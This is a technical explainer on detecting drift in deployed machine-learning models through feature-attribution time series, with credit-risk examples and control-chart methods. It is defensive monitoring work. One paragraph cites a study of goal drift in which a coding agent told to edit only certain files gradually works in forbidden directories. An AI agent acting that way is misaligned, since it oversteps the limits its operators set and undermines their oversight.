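# Monitoring drift in deployed models with feature attributions over time

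## What an attribution monitor measures and what it should warn of

Attribution monitoring tracks a deployed machine-learning model by measuring how much each input contributes to each output. Software records these measurements as a time series, and a change in the series may be a sign that something has gone wrong. The method appeals most to people who cannot quickly check whether the model is right.

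Lenders can wait months to learn whether a model's predictions were right. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, describe data from a major financial company that scored credit-card applicants for their risk of default. The task was to predict default within nine months of opening the account, using ten facts about each applicant, such as a credit bureau score, existing balances and the number of recent credit inquiries. A default is known when it happens, but the company must wait the full nine months to confirm that a customer has not defaulted. If a model began to misjudge applicants in January 2007, the company could not work out a full error rate for that month's customers until October. Defaults are also rare (3,536 among 196,587 customers), so detecting a change takes many accounts even after the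 outcomes are known.

A nine-month wait for outcomes is short for consumer credit, where Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the usual delay at 12 to 36 months. The outcomes are also incomplete. Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that the lender learns what happened to the people who got a loan, but never how the people it turned away would have done.

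The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, recommends checking such a model through "outcomes analysis", which compares its outputs with what actually happened, and through ongoing monitoring. Outcomes analysis has to wait until new customers' outcomes are known, but ongoing monitoring can start on the first day if there is something else to measure.

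In the meantime the company has the applications, the model and the model's scores. Applicants change all the time, so comparing this month's applications with last year's would show many changes that make no difference to the scores. Attributions weigh each change by its effect on the output. Suppose the bureau score had accounted for most of the variation in predicted risk throughout 2006, and by March 2007 mortgage balances accounted for just as much. The company wouldn't know yet whether the predictions had got worse, but it would know that it was now turning people down on different grounds from the ones it had checked, and an analyst could look into the mortgage field right away.

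Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) write in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* that attribution drift can give an early signal of falling accuracy without anyone having to collect the true outcomes. However, their case study tests alarms about bias rather than attributions, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

### How to compute an attribution

A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to one output of a model. The best-known definition comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features, and let $\mathrm{val}(T)$ be the model's average output when the features in a subset $T$ take this applicant's values and the others vary as they do across the population. The Shapley value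 of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(\mathrm{val}(T \cup \{j\}) - \mathrm{val}(T)\bigr)$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $j$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

For example, a model might predict the risk of default from only two features, income and existing debt, with an average prediction of 10%. For an applicant with a low income and a lot of debt, fixing income alone at the applicant's value raises the average to 14%, fixing debt alone raises it to 16%, and fixing both raises it to 26%. Debt adds 6 points if it is fixed first (10 to 16) and 12 if it is fixed second (14 to 26), so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 9 points. Income adds 4 points if first and 10 if second, so its Shapley value is 7 points. The two values sum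 to 16 points, the gap between this applicant's 26% and the average of 10%. Shapley values always sum to the gap between the prediction and the average, a property called efficiency.

A feature's Shapley value depends on the population as well as on the model. Mougan Navarro notes that for a linear model it is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average (in one of the two common variants, this requires independent features). One variant lets the remaining features vary freely, while the other varies them in keeping with the features already fixed. When features are correlated, the two can give different numbers for the same applicant, so a monitor that switches variants partway through can produce a jump that reflects only the switch.

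An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, 1,024 of them for ten features and over a million for twenty. In practice people use one of these:

- SHAP is a family of algorithms that compute or approximate Shapley values, with fast versions for particular kinds of model such as decision trees.
- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one, whose coefficients serve as the attributions.
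- Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each input, that is, how fast the output would change if the input changed a little.
- Attention weights are numbers that some neural networks, including most language models, already compute to mix information from different parts of the input, so they cost nothing extra, but a large weight need not mean a large effect on the output.

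### From attributions to an alarm

The monitor first collects all inputs or only a sample of them, since attributions take much more computation than predictions. It then computes attributions for each collected input, using the same method and baseline population every time.

The monitor then summarizes the attributions in each batch, because nobody can watch thousands of separate explanations. Nigenda and colleagues group the data by the hour. A card issuer with about a thousand customers a week, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, might prefer weekly batches. The summary is usually the mean absolute value, because positive and negative attributions cancel out in a plain average. In a linear model, they average to exactly zero over the baseline population no matter how much the feature matters. However, the mean absolute value doesn't change if a feature that used to raise the predicted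 risk starts lowering it by the same amount.

The monitor then compares each new summary with a reference window, a period of normal operation that supplies the baseline and the alarm limits. Zhang and colleagues fitted their models to data from 2003 to 2005, set the limits on data from 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. Their monitor uses outcomes rather than attributions, but an attribution monitor can divide its data by time in the same way. Some systems, including Amazon's, use the training data as the baseline instead. The choice matters because the monitor treats any problem already present in the baseline as normal.

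Finally, a change detector raises the alarm, such as a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until their sum crosses a limit. The alarm can identify the feature whose attribution changed, but a person has to find out why it changed.

### What can change

Zhang and colleagues factor the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$ as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$. Each of the two most common kinds of drift is a change in one of these factors.

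Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In an example from Nigenda and colleagues, a lender made the age field on its loan application optional, so a model trained on complete forms began to receive forms with no age.

Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. When mortgage rates fall, monthly payments fall too, and the same income can support a bigger loan. A model trained when rates were high will keep rejecting people who can now afford to borrow. Nigenda and colleagues also use this example, and their alert came from a fall in the F score, an accuracy measure that needs the true outcomes.

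Concept shift on its own can't be detected without outcomes. Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club by changing the relation between the inputs and repayment while leaving the inputs alone. Four label-free measures (the distribution of scores, the distribution of features, and two measures of the model's confidence) did not change at all in any time window, because a model with fixed parameters gives the same scores to the same applications, whatever the borrowers do afterwards. Attributions were not among the four measures, but they also depend only on the model and its inputs, so the result applies to them as well. An attribution monitor can therefore catch a concept shift only if the inputs change along with it. They may well do so in a credit crisis, as different people apply for different reasons, but the lender can't count on it.

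The model itself can also change, because someone retrains it, a supplier swaps in a new version, or a faulty update alters its parameters. *FMMO* (2026), which proposes a framework for monitoring models when labels are late, assumes that a deployed model's logic does not change, and most work on attribution monitoring concerns such frozen models. An operator who reaches a model through another company's service can't be sure that it is frozen. A probe set of fixed inputs helps detect changes. If the same inputs give different attributions this month, either the model has changed or the measurement is noisy.

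Behavioural change means a change in what a model outputs or does on comparable inputs. A frozen loan model can approve fewer people this year than last without any behavioural change, because this year's applicants are weaker. It is harder to separate behavioural change from a change in inputs when a language model works as an agent, since its input includes the whole record of its work so far. It can act very differently in hour five than in hour one, even though its parameters are the same.

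Goal drift is the kind of drift that worries people most. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. Their example is a coding agent that is told to modify only certain files, complies at first, and gradually extends its work into forbidden directories. They measure drift from agents' actions and make no claims about internal states. An attribution monitor would have to detect an earlier sign, such as the original instruction contributing less to each new action.

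### Three tests of an early warning

An attribution series is useful as an early warning if it changes when the model's behaviour changes, does so before harm is measurable, and otherwise stays stable. Many studies examine only one of these conditions.

When the experimenter can alter the model, the easiest property to check is whether the series responds to the model's behaviour. The experimenter runs a probe set through the model before and after changing it and compares the attributions. With a frozen model, the nearest equivalent is to check whether the series follows changes in the model's outputs or moves with every change in the inputs. If it moves with every change in the inputs, monitoring the inputs directly would do the same job with less computation.

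Timing gets less attention. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, complain that earlier studies ask whether attributions change and not whether they change before performance falls. They define the lead time as

$$L = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

so that a positive $L$ means the alarm came first. The harm in this formula is the onset of the damage, which researchers can date afterwards from the true outcomes. It is not the day on which the operator would have found out. Say a card issuer's model starts misjudging applicants on 1 March and the attribution alarm comes on 15 March. The lead time is minus two weeks, so as an early warning the monitor has failed. The full outcomes for the 1 March customers won't be in until December, however, so the company has still gained eight and a half months. That is worth a lot of money, but the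 loans from those two weeks are already on the books.

A monitor that relies on labels can miss a decline entirely if the labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates drift in mental-health data and tests a detector that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that prove correct, drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the detector fired shortly after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended. The label-free monitors in the same work did no better. None gave a reliable signal as precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a model is still performing well.

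Lead time also depends on what a study counts as harm, so the same alarm could be early by one measure and late by another. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that a credit model can keep ranking applicants in nearly the same order while the real default rates behind its scores shift. A ranking measure would then show little change, but a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities may already be losing money.

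False alarms tend to determine whether people keep a monitor switched on. A system that checks ten features every hour makes 87,600 comparisons a year. If one in a thousand gives a false alarm, the system produces about 88 a year, or one every four days. Real but harmless changes also trigger alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that methods that compare distributions don't need labels but can detect shifts that have no effect on performance. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice.

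An experiment can check for this only if it includes changes that should not produce a warning. Szandala and Raczkowski include a harmless change, where any alarm is false, and a sudden failure with no gradual phase before it, where an apparent early warning would be suspicious. Without such controls, a monitor that reacts to everything will look excellent, because every shift in the experiment is one it should catch.

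## What a change in attributions can reveal in theory

Some of what an attribution series can detect follows from arithmetic alone. The easiest case is a linear model with independent features, where the whole series can be worked out by hand.

### The linear case

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i x_i$, and feature $i$ has an average of $\mu_i$ in the baseline population. With the features in a subset $T$ fixed at one applicant's values, the average output is

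$$\mathrm{val}(T) = b + \sum_{i \in T} a_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin T} a_i \mu_i$$

Adding feature $j$ to $T$ replaces $a_j\mu_j$ with $a_j x_j$. That changes the output by the same amount whatever else is in $T$, so the average over all orders is that amount too:

$$\phi_j = a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and gave this formula as a corollary. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the full proof. For a batch of applicants whose average on feature $j$ is $m_j$, the mean signed attribution is $a_j(m_j - \mu_j)$, the weight times the shift in the input mean.

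Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, their weights are 2 and 0.1, and both averages rise by 1. Charts of the inputs show two equal shifts, but the mean attributions move from zero to 2 and 0.1. The first feature accounts for about 95% of the 2.1-point rise in the average output, so an analyst knows to investigate it first.

Control charts usually lose this advantage because they compare a change with the normal variation of the series. The normal variation of an attribution is also proportional to the weight, so the weight cancels. In batches of 100 applicants, a rise of 1 in either feature is ten standard errors, whether the chart follows inputs or attributions. The attribution charts would then raise the same alarms as the input charts but take more computation. To keep the weighting, the monitor has to apply one limit to all features in units of the output, such as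 half a point of predicted risk.

A monitor that records only the mean absolute attribution, the usual summary, will be slow to detect a small, steady shift in one direction. If the first feature is normally distributed, its mean absolute attribution in the reference window is about 1.60. A rise of 1 in the feature's average lifts that to 2.33. A rise of 0.1 lifts it by only half a percent, although the signed mean goes from 0 to 0.2. If instead the feature's spread doubles around the same average, the mean absolute attribution doubles and the signed mean stays at zero.

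With correlated features, the formula still holds for the variant of Shapley values that lets the remaining features vary freely. The other variant can give an attribution to a feature that the model ignores. Let $f = 2x_1$, with a second feature $x_2$ that has no weight but a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ (both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Fixing $x_2$ first changes the expected output to $1.6x_2$, and fixing it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, $0.8x_2$. If the average of $x_2$ now rises by 1 while $x_1$ stays the same, no output changes, but the series for $x_2$ rises by 0.8 and the series for $x_1$ falls by 0.8. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of variant depends on whether the user cares about the model or about the relations in the data. Monitoring how a model uses its inputs requires the first variant.

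### Attributions of a frozen model

Nonlinear models have no such simple formula, but if the parameters, the attribution method and the baseline are all fixed, the attributions are still a function of the inputs (apart from any random error in computing them). They therefore add no information about the world beyond what the inputs and the model provide. Two batches with the same distribution of inputs must have the same distribution of attributions.

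Attributions weight each change in the inputs by how much the model uses it. This can help because most input monitors check one feature at a time. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, give an example with the model $f = xz + y + z$. In the reference batch, the three cases are (1,1,1), (2,2,2) and (3,3,3), with outputs of 3, 8 and 15. In the new batch, they are (3,1,2), (1,2,3) and (2,3,1), with outputs of 9, 8 and 6. Each feature still takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once, so separate charts of the three inputs show no change. But with the reference batch as the baseline, the mean Shapley values of $x$ and $z$ each fall from 0 to −0.5, which together account for the whole one-point fall in the average output.

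A chart of the outputs would have revealed that one too. Because of efficiency, a chart of the average output is also a chart of the sum of the mean Shapley values. Charting each feature's mean separately adds information only when those means change and their sum doesn't. For example, mortgage balances might add three points more to the average predicted risk than they did last year, while credit bureau scores add three points less. The average prediction stays at 10%, so only the attributions show the change.

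In theory, a change in attributions could give an early warning of drift, before a model's predictions change. Shanbhag and colleagues imagine a camera that slowly rotates because its hinge is failing. A robust face detector copes for a while, so its predictions stay the same, but the attributions move to different regions of the image. The early warning works only if the model can still reach the right answer from the remaining information. They left the idea for future work.

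Attributions can't detect a pure concept shift, and neither could the four label-free measures in Solozobov's test. If the true effect of the first feature in the linear example drops from 2 to 0 while the mix of applicants stays the same, the model becomes badly wrong about nearly everyone, but the distribution of each feature's attributions doesn't change. *Explanation Shift* (2023), which proposes monitoring the distribution of attributions, acknowledges that the method cannot detect concept shift and so cannot predict a loss of performance without labels.

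Models that take past outcomes as an input are a partial exception. A credit model might use the recent default rate in the applicant's postcode, which would rise in a crisis. But that is a change in the inputs, and an ordinary chart of the default rate would show it.

Once some labels arrive, other methods can examine the relation between features and labels directly. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) attribute the loss of performance, rather than the model's output, to a small set of features whose relation to the labels has changed. They report that their method needs few samples from the new conditions, which matters to a lender with few confirmed defaults.

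### When the model itself changes

After retraining, a concept shift can change the attributions, because the new model learns the new relation. The live series can then move because of both the inputs and the model update. If the weight on a feature goes from 2 to 3 in the same month as its average rises by 1, the mean attribution rises from 0 to 3. The old model would have given 2 on the new applicants, so an analyst who still has it can assign 2 to the change in inputs and 1 to the update. The two effects can't be separated using the series alone.

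A probe set removes the ambiguity. The operator stores, say, 500 past applications with their attributions, and recomputes the attributions after every update. When the weight goes from 2 to 3, the attribution for a stored applicant who is 1.5 above average on the feature goes from 3 to 4.5, regardless of who else applied that month.

Signed attributions cancel out when averaged over a probe set that has the same average as the baseline population, so they have to be compared applicant by applicant or as absolute values. The baseline must also stay fixed. If it comes from the training data, retraining replaces it, and every attribution can change even where the weights don't.

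With Shapley values, subtracting the old attributions from the new ones has an exact meaning. They are linear over models, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* notes, so with the same baseline

$$\phi(f_{\text{new}}) - \phi(f_{\text{old}}) = \phi(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})$$

Subtracting the old model's attribution from the new model's gives the attribution of the difference between the two models. Some other methods are less reliable. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings can violate a property they call consistency, so a feature could contribute more in the new model and still get a lower attribution.

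In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtracted one model's attributions from the other's in 45 pairs of models, using five kinds of classifier and three small standard datasets. They computed attributions by occlusion, which sets one feature to its training average and records how far the score drops. They kept the inputs, the baseline and the class of interest the same for both models in a pair. For some large design changes, the total change in attributions correlated almost perfectly with the change in output. For example, the correlation was 0.998 when they swapped the kernel (the similarity function) of a support vector machine on breast cancer data. For random forests, the correlation averaged 0.81 and varied widely.

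For five pairs the attributions passed the opposite check, with identical top-ten features and no discrepancy between the changes in attributions and in output. Hemmat and Fatemi call such updates cosmetic, but in each pair the two versions are really the same model. Three pairs differ only in the algorithm that searches for the nearest neighbours, and both algorithms find the same neighbours. One pair uses two rules for a kernel setting that give the same number on standardized data. The last uses two rules for how many features a tree considers at each split, and with 13 features both rules give 3. These results therefore confirm that the measurement adds no noise of its own. They don't show how far attributions move after an ordinary retraining on fresh data, because all 45 pairs vary the settings while keeping the data the same.

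Attributions can also stay the same when an update changes the outputs. If the supplier adds five points to every score, the constant $b$ and the baseline average both rise by five, and no Shapley value changes. A lender with a fixed cut-off would turn away more people, even though the attribution chart stayed flat. The average output is therefore worth plotting next to the attributions.

Ranking features by attribution hides even more. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes an industrial model that predicts a flue-gas measurement. The researchers updated the model by three methods, using batches of five and eight days. The temperature of the secondary air outlet stayed the most important feature throughout, and the order of the other features hardly changed, although the data showed both data drift and concept drift. The researchers take the steady order as a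 sign that the models are stable. That may be right, but the sizes of the attributions did vary, and a ranking is a coarse summary of them. In the linear example, the weight of 0.1 could grow nineteenfold without overtaking the weight of 2.

### Attributing the drift itself

A monitor can also wait until the predictions have drifted and then divide up the drift, instead of computing attributions for each prediction and following their average. Shanbhag and colleagues proposed this method, called GroupShapley, in 2021. It measures the distance between the predictions for an old batch and a new one, and treats the features (or combinations of features and days) as the players in Shapley's game. It replaces the new batch's values with the corresponding old ones, one group at a time, and records how much the distance shrinks, averaged over all orders of replacement.

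They tested GroupShapley on an invented salary model with 2,000 records for each of three days. On the second day, a bug changed "Springfield" to "springfield", and the model treated everyone as living in the other, lower-paid town. GroupShapley measured a drift of $7,022 and attributed it to location on day two, out of 15 combinations of feature and day. They compared this with a classifier trained to detect the drift from the data. Its most important features should indicate the cause. At first, location was the most important feature for the classifier too. When they added a drift in years of experience, experience became the most important instead, although each year adds only $100 in the salary formula.

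That is a predictable weakness of any method that explains the data without the deployed model. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) also train a model to distinguish data from before and after a change, and then explain that model. This makes sense for finding a leak in a water network, where the change in the data is what matters. Their method would give equal importance to the two features with weights 2 and 0.1.

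In a linear model, attributing the drift in the average prediction gives the same answer as averaging the individual attributions, since swapping one feature's values changes the average by $a_j(m_j - \mu_j)$ in any order. The two approaches can differ when drift is measured by something other than a difference in averages. Suppose $f = x + y - z$ and a single case moves from (0,0,0) to (1,2,3), so the output is 0 both times. A difference in averages gives attributions of 1, 2 and −3, which reveal the offsetting changes. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions have moved regardless of direction, gives 0, 0 and 0, hiding changes that might have served as an early warning.

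*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) attributes the shift in a model's average prediction to changes in conditional probabilities in the population, such as the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. In a single decision tree, each split has one such probability. The method calculates the average prediction for every combination of old and new probabilities, multiplying the probabilities along each path to get the share of cases in each leaf. It then computes the Shapley values from these averages. In a toy tree with three splits, the average prediction rises by 0.26. The first split's attribution is larger than the whole rise, another's is negative, and the third's is zero because its probability didn't change.

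In a forest of many trees, one tree's splits no longer determine the output, so the method adds an "unexplained" term and keeps the tree for which this term is smallest. In a forest of 100 trees for breast cancer data, the unexplained share ranged from 31.2% for the worst tree to 0.4% for the best. Across 250 real shifts between US states and years in census data, it averaged under 6% for every kind of model. A small unexplained share shows only that the chosen factors add up to nearly the total change. Several trees with quite different splits might meet that standard, so an analyst should compare a few of the best ones before settling on an explanation.

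"Fewer employed applicants earn under $50,000" is much more useful to a lender than "the attribution of income has moved". But the approach adds little as a source of alarms, because it starts from a shift in the predictions that a simple chart of them would already have shown. It is better suited to finding the cause after an alarm.

### Explaining the change between two versions

For language models, the more pressing question is usually what an update did. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that current methods can't answer it. They define a behavioural shift as a change in some measured behaviour $B$ between consecutive versions that exceeds a chosen threshold:

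$$\lVert B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}}) \rVert > \varepsilon_B$$

In their view, an explanation of the shift must cover the old model, the new model and the intervention that turned one into the other. They list ten requirements for such an explanation. A probe set meets the first, which is a shared basis for measurement. Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's does not by itself meet two of the harder requirements, showing that the change is specific to this intervention and testing its cause.

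Their own experiment is a fair test of the argument. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A placebo model, fine-tuned the same way on correct advice, recommended urgent care in 36.6% of its answers, not significantly different from the original model.

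They then computed attributions for the words of the prompt with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For one representative prompt, the new model's attributions alone were highest for "headache". Subtracting the old model's attributions showed that "mild" had gained the most, and this held when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this result "primarily correlational". To investigate the cause, they copied the old model's internal activations at one late layer into the new model as it wrote its answers, which brought urgent-care recommendations back up to 22.6%. Doing the same at an early layer did not help.

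Subtraction found something that a single explanation missed, so the paper's title is slightly too critical of the method. Integrated Gradients, like Shapley values, is linear over models, so if both models are scored on the same answer, the difference between their explanations explains the change in score in terms of the words in the prompt. The paper is right that this difference doesn't reveal the mechanism or which part of the training was responsible. Copying activations doesn't settle the role of "mild" either, because it tests a layer rather than a word. A direct test would be to delete "mild" from the prompts and count both models' recommendations again.

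In a further experiment, on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers did change the words, adding "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the recommendations of the model trained on bad medical advice barely changed. A placebo model trained on creative writing showed no significant increase either. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that comparing with the original model alone would have led them to wrongly blame the medical training.

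The 93 prompts are too few to tell whether the model trained on bad advice lost its sensitivity because of that advice. The 95% interval for the effect of the added words runs from 2.2 to 17.2 points in the original and from −4.3 to 12.9 points in the placebo. These intervals overlap so much that the placebo may have lost no sensitivity at all.

The case for a placebo is still strong, for alarms as much as for explanations. An operator who compares attributions before and after an update needs to know how far they move when the update is harmless, and a placebo update can measure that. But it requires access to the training process, which a company that rents its model from a supplier doesn't have. Such a company can at least run the probe set and count the answers first. In the medical example, a simple search for phrases that recommend urgent care found the drop from 29.0% to 10.8% without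 computing any attributions.

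## Control charts and change detectors for attribution series

An attribution series moves a little from batch to batch even when nothing is wrong, so a monitor needs a rule for how much movement should raise an alarm. Control charts provide such a rule. Manufacturers have used them since the 1920s to detect when a machine starts making faulty parts, but they work on any series of numbers.

Operators usually standardize a series before charting it, which means the same limits can serve every feature. The standardized value is $z_i = (x_i - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$, where $x_i$ is the value in period $i$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation over the reference window. For example, if the mean absolute attribution of the credit bureau score averaged 3.0 points over the reference window, with a weekly standard deviation of 0.2 points, a week at 3.3 points becomes $(3.3 - 3.0)/0.2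 = 1.5$.

### Shewhart charts and CUSUM

The oldest control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. It works well for large jumps, such as when a broken data feed sets a field to zero. It is poor at detecting small, lasting shifts because it checks each value separately.

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954 to catch such shifts. It keeps two running sums, one for increases and one for decreases, and both start at zero:

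$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + z_i - k)$$

$$C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - z_i - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold $h$. It subtracts the allowance $k$ from every deviation, so the sums keep returning to zero under ordinary noise. Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that a chart with this $k$ detects a shift of that size faster than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

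Here is an upper CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$ over seven weeks:

| Week | $z_i$ | $z_i - k$ | $C_i^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The sum passes 4 in week seven, so the chart raises an alarm. A three-sigma Shewhart chart raises none, because the largest value is only 1.6. The CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. The sum was last at zero in week one, which suggests the shift began in week two. The six values since then average about 1.3 standard deviations above the baseline.

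### How long a chart takes to raise an alarm

The usual way to compare charts is by their average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The software company SAS publishes tables of run lengths for CUSUM charts, and a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives them for Shewhart charts too. For two-sided charts with $k = 0.5$, they are:

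| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, three-sigma | CUSUM, $h = 4$ | CUSUM, $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 167.7 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

For a card issuer with weekly batches, the CUSUM with $h = 4$ gives a false alarm about every three years and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about eight weeks. The Shewhart chart takes 44 weeks on average to detect the same shift. Full outcomes take nine months, so the issuer would already have them for the first affected customers by then.

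For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, so many operators run both. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues similarly found that, for medical images, three-sigma limits worked well for picking out single images of the wrong kind and CUSUM worked well for detecting small, persistent drifts. In a simulation with 100 chest X-ray cases a day, their method took at most two days to detect a rise in the share of wrong images from 0–1% to 3–5%. They charted each image's distance from normal images rather than attributions.

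A CUSUM can also start from $h/2$ instead of zero. With $h = 5$, this head start cuts the detection time for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 observations, while the run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. The head start therefore suits the weeks after a model update, when problems are more likely.

### EWMA, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks a smoothed version of the series, $w_i = \lambda z_i + (1-\lambda) w_{i-1}$, in which older values gradually lose weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and limits that settle at ±0.98, its run lengths are almost the same as those of the CUSUM with $h = 5$, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste. In the seven-week example, the smoothed value reaches 0.99 in week seven and triggers an alarm.

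Drift-detection software often offers the Page-Hinkley test. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, point out that it is mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM. The test adds up the values of $z_i - k$ without resetting the total to zero, and raises an alarm when the total climbs more than $h$ above its lowest point. In the example, the total is −0.3 after week one and 4.4 after week seven, a climb of 4.7, the same as before.

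The two differ in how people choose the baseline. Quality engineers use a target or the mean of a reference window, while users of Page-Hinkley most often take the average of all values so far, including the current one. With this running average, a slow drift also shifts the baseline, which delays the alarm. Franck and colleagues also find little to no discussion of a series' normal variation in the concept drift literature, although $h$ and $k$ mean little unless that variation is known.

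ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values instead of a fixed baseline. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points, and drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. This is useful if the normal level of a series changes for good reasons. However, *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing windows can work badly for gradual drift. Once ADWIN has dropped the old values, the absence of an alarm means only that nothing has changed recently. A lender that validated its model in 2006 needs a fixed baseline to check whether the model still works as it did then.

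### Fifty features at once

A model with 50 features needs 50 charts, and their false alarms add up. A two-sided CUSUM with $h = 4$ gives one false alarm per 168 steps on average. If each chart restarts after an alarm, 50 of them give $50/168 \approx 0.30$ false alarms per step, or about two a week with daily batches. If the charts are also independent, some alarms coincide, and the analyst gets at least one about every four steps. Correlation between the features doesn't lower the total, but it makes the alarms cluster.

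A higher threshold is the simplest remedy. With $h = 6$, SAS gives a run length of 1,277, so 50 charts produce one false alarm about every 26 steps. Each extra unit of $h$ multiplies the run length by about 2.7 and adds only two steps to the time needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation. By extrapolation from the table, a threshold of about 7.9 would bring the whole set back to one false alarm in 168 steps, and detection would take about 16 steps instead of 8. The longer delay is worth accepting for a 50-fold reduction in false alarms, unless the harm comes quickly.

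The alternative is a single multivariate chart. Zhang and colleagues used a multivariate EWMA, or MEWMA, on a vector that they computed from outcomes, but it works in the same way on a vector of attributions $\mathbf{s}_t$. The chart smooths the whole vector and then measures its distance from the baseline with Hotelling's $T^2$:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \lambda \mathbf{s}_t + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{z}_{t-1}$$

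$$T_t^2 = (\mathbf{z}_t - \bar{\mathbf{s}})^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{z}_t - \bar{\mathbf{s}})$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ is the mean vector and $\hat{\Sigma}$ the covariance matrix during normal operation. The covariance matrix lets the chart detect unusual combinations. Suppose the attributions of income and savings normally move together, with a correlation of 0.8, and take $\lambda = 1$ so that there is no smoothing. If both rise by 1.5 standard deviations, $T^2$ is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If income rises by 1.5 standard deviations and savings falls by the same amount, $T^2$ is 22.5, well past 11.8, the limit that gives the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart. Neither feature would have raised an alarm alone.

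The formula requires inverting the covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$, which is impossible if the components always add up to the same total. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) tracks a fraud model's monthly attributions and scales them to sum to one. This makes features easy to compare, but a rise in one share forces the others down. To make the matrix invertible, an operator can leave out one feature, since the others determine its share, or add a small constant to each diagonal entry, as Zhang and colleagues do.

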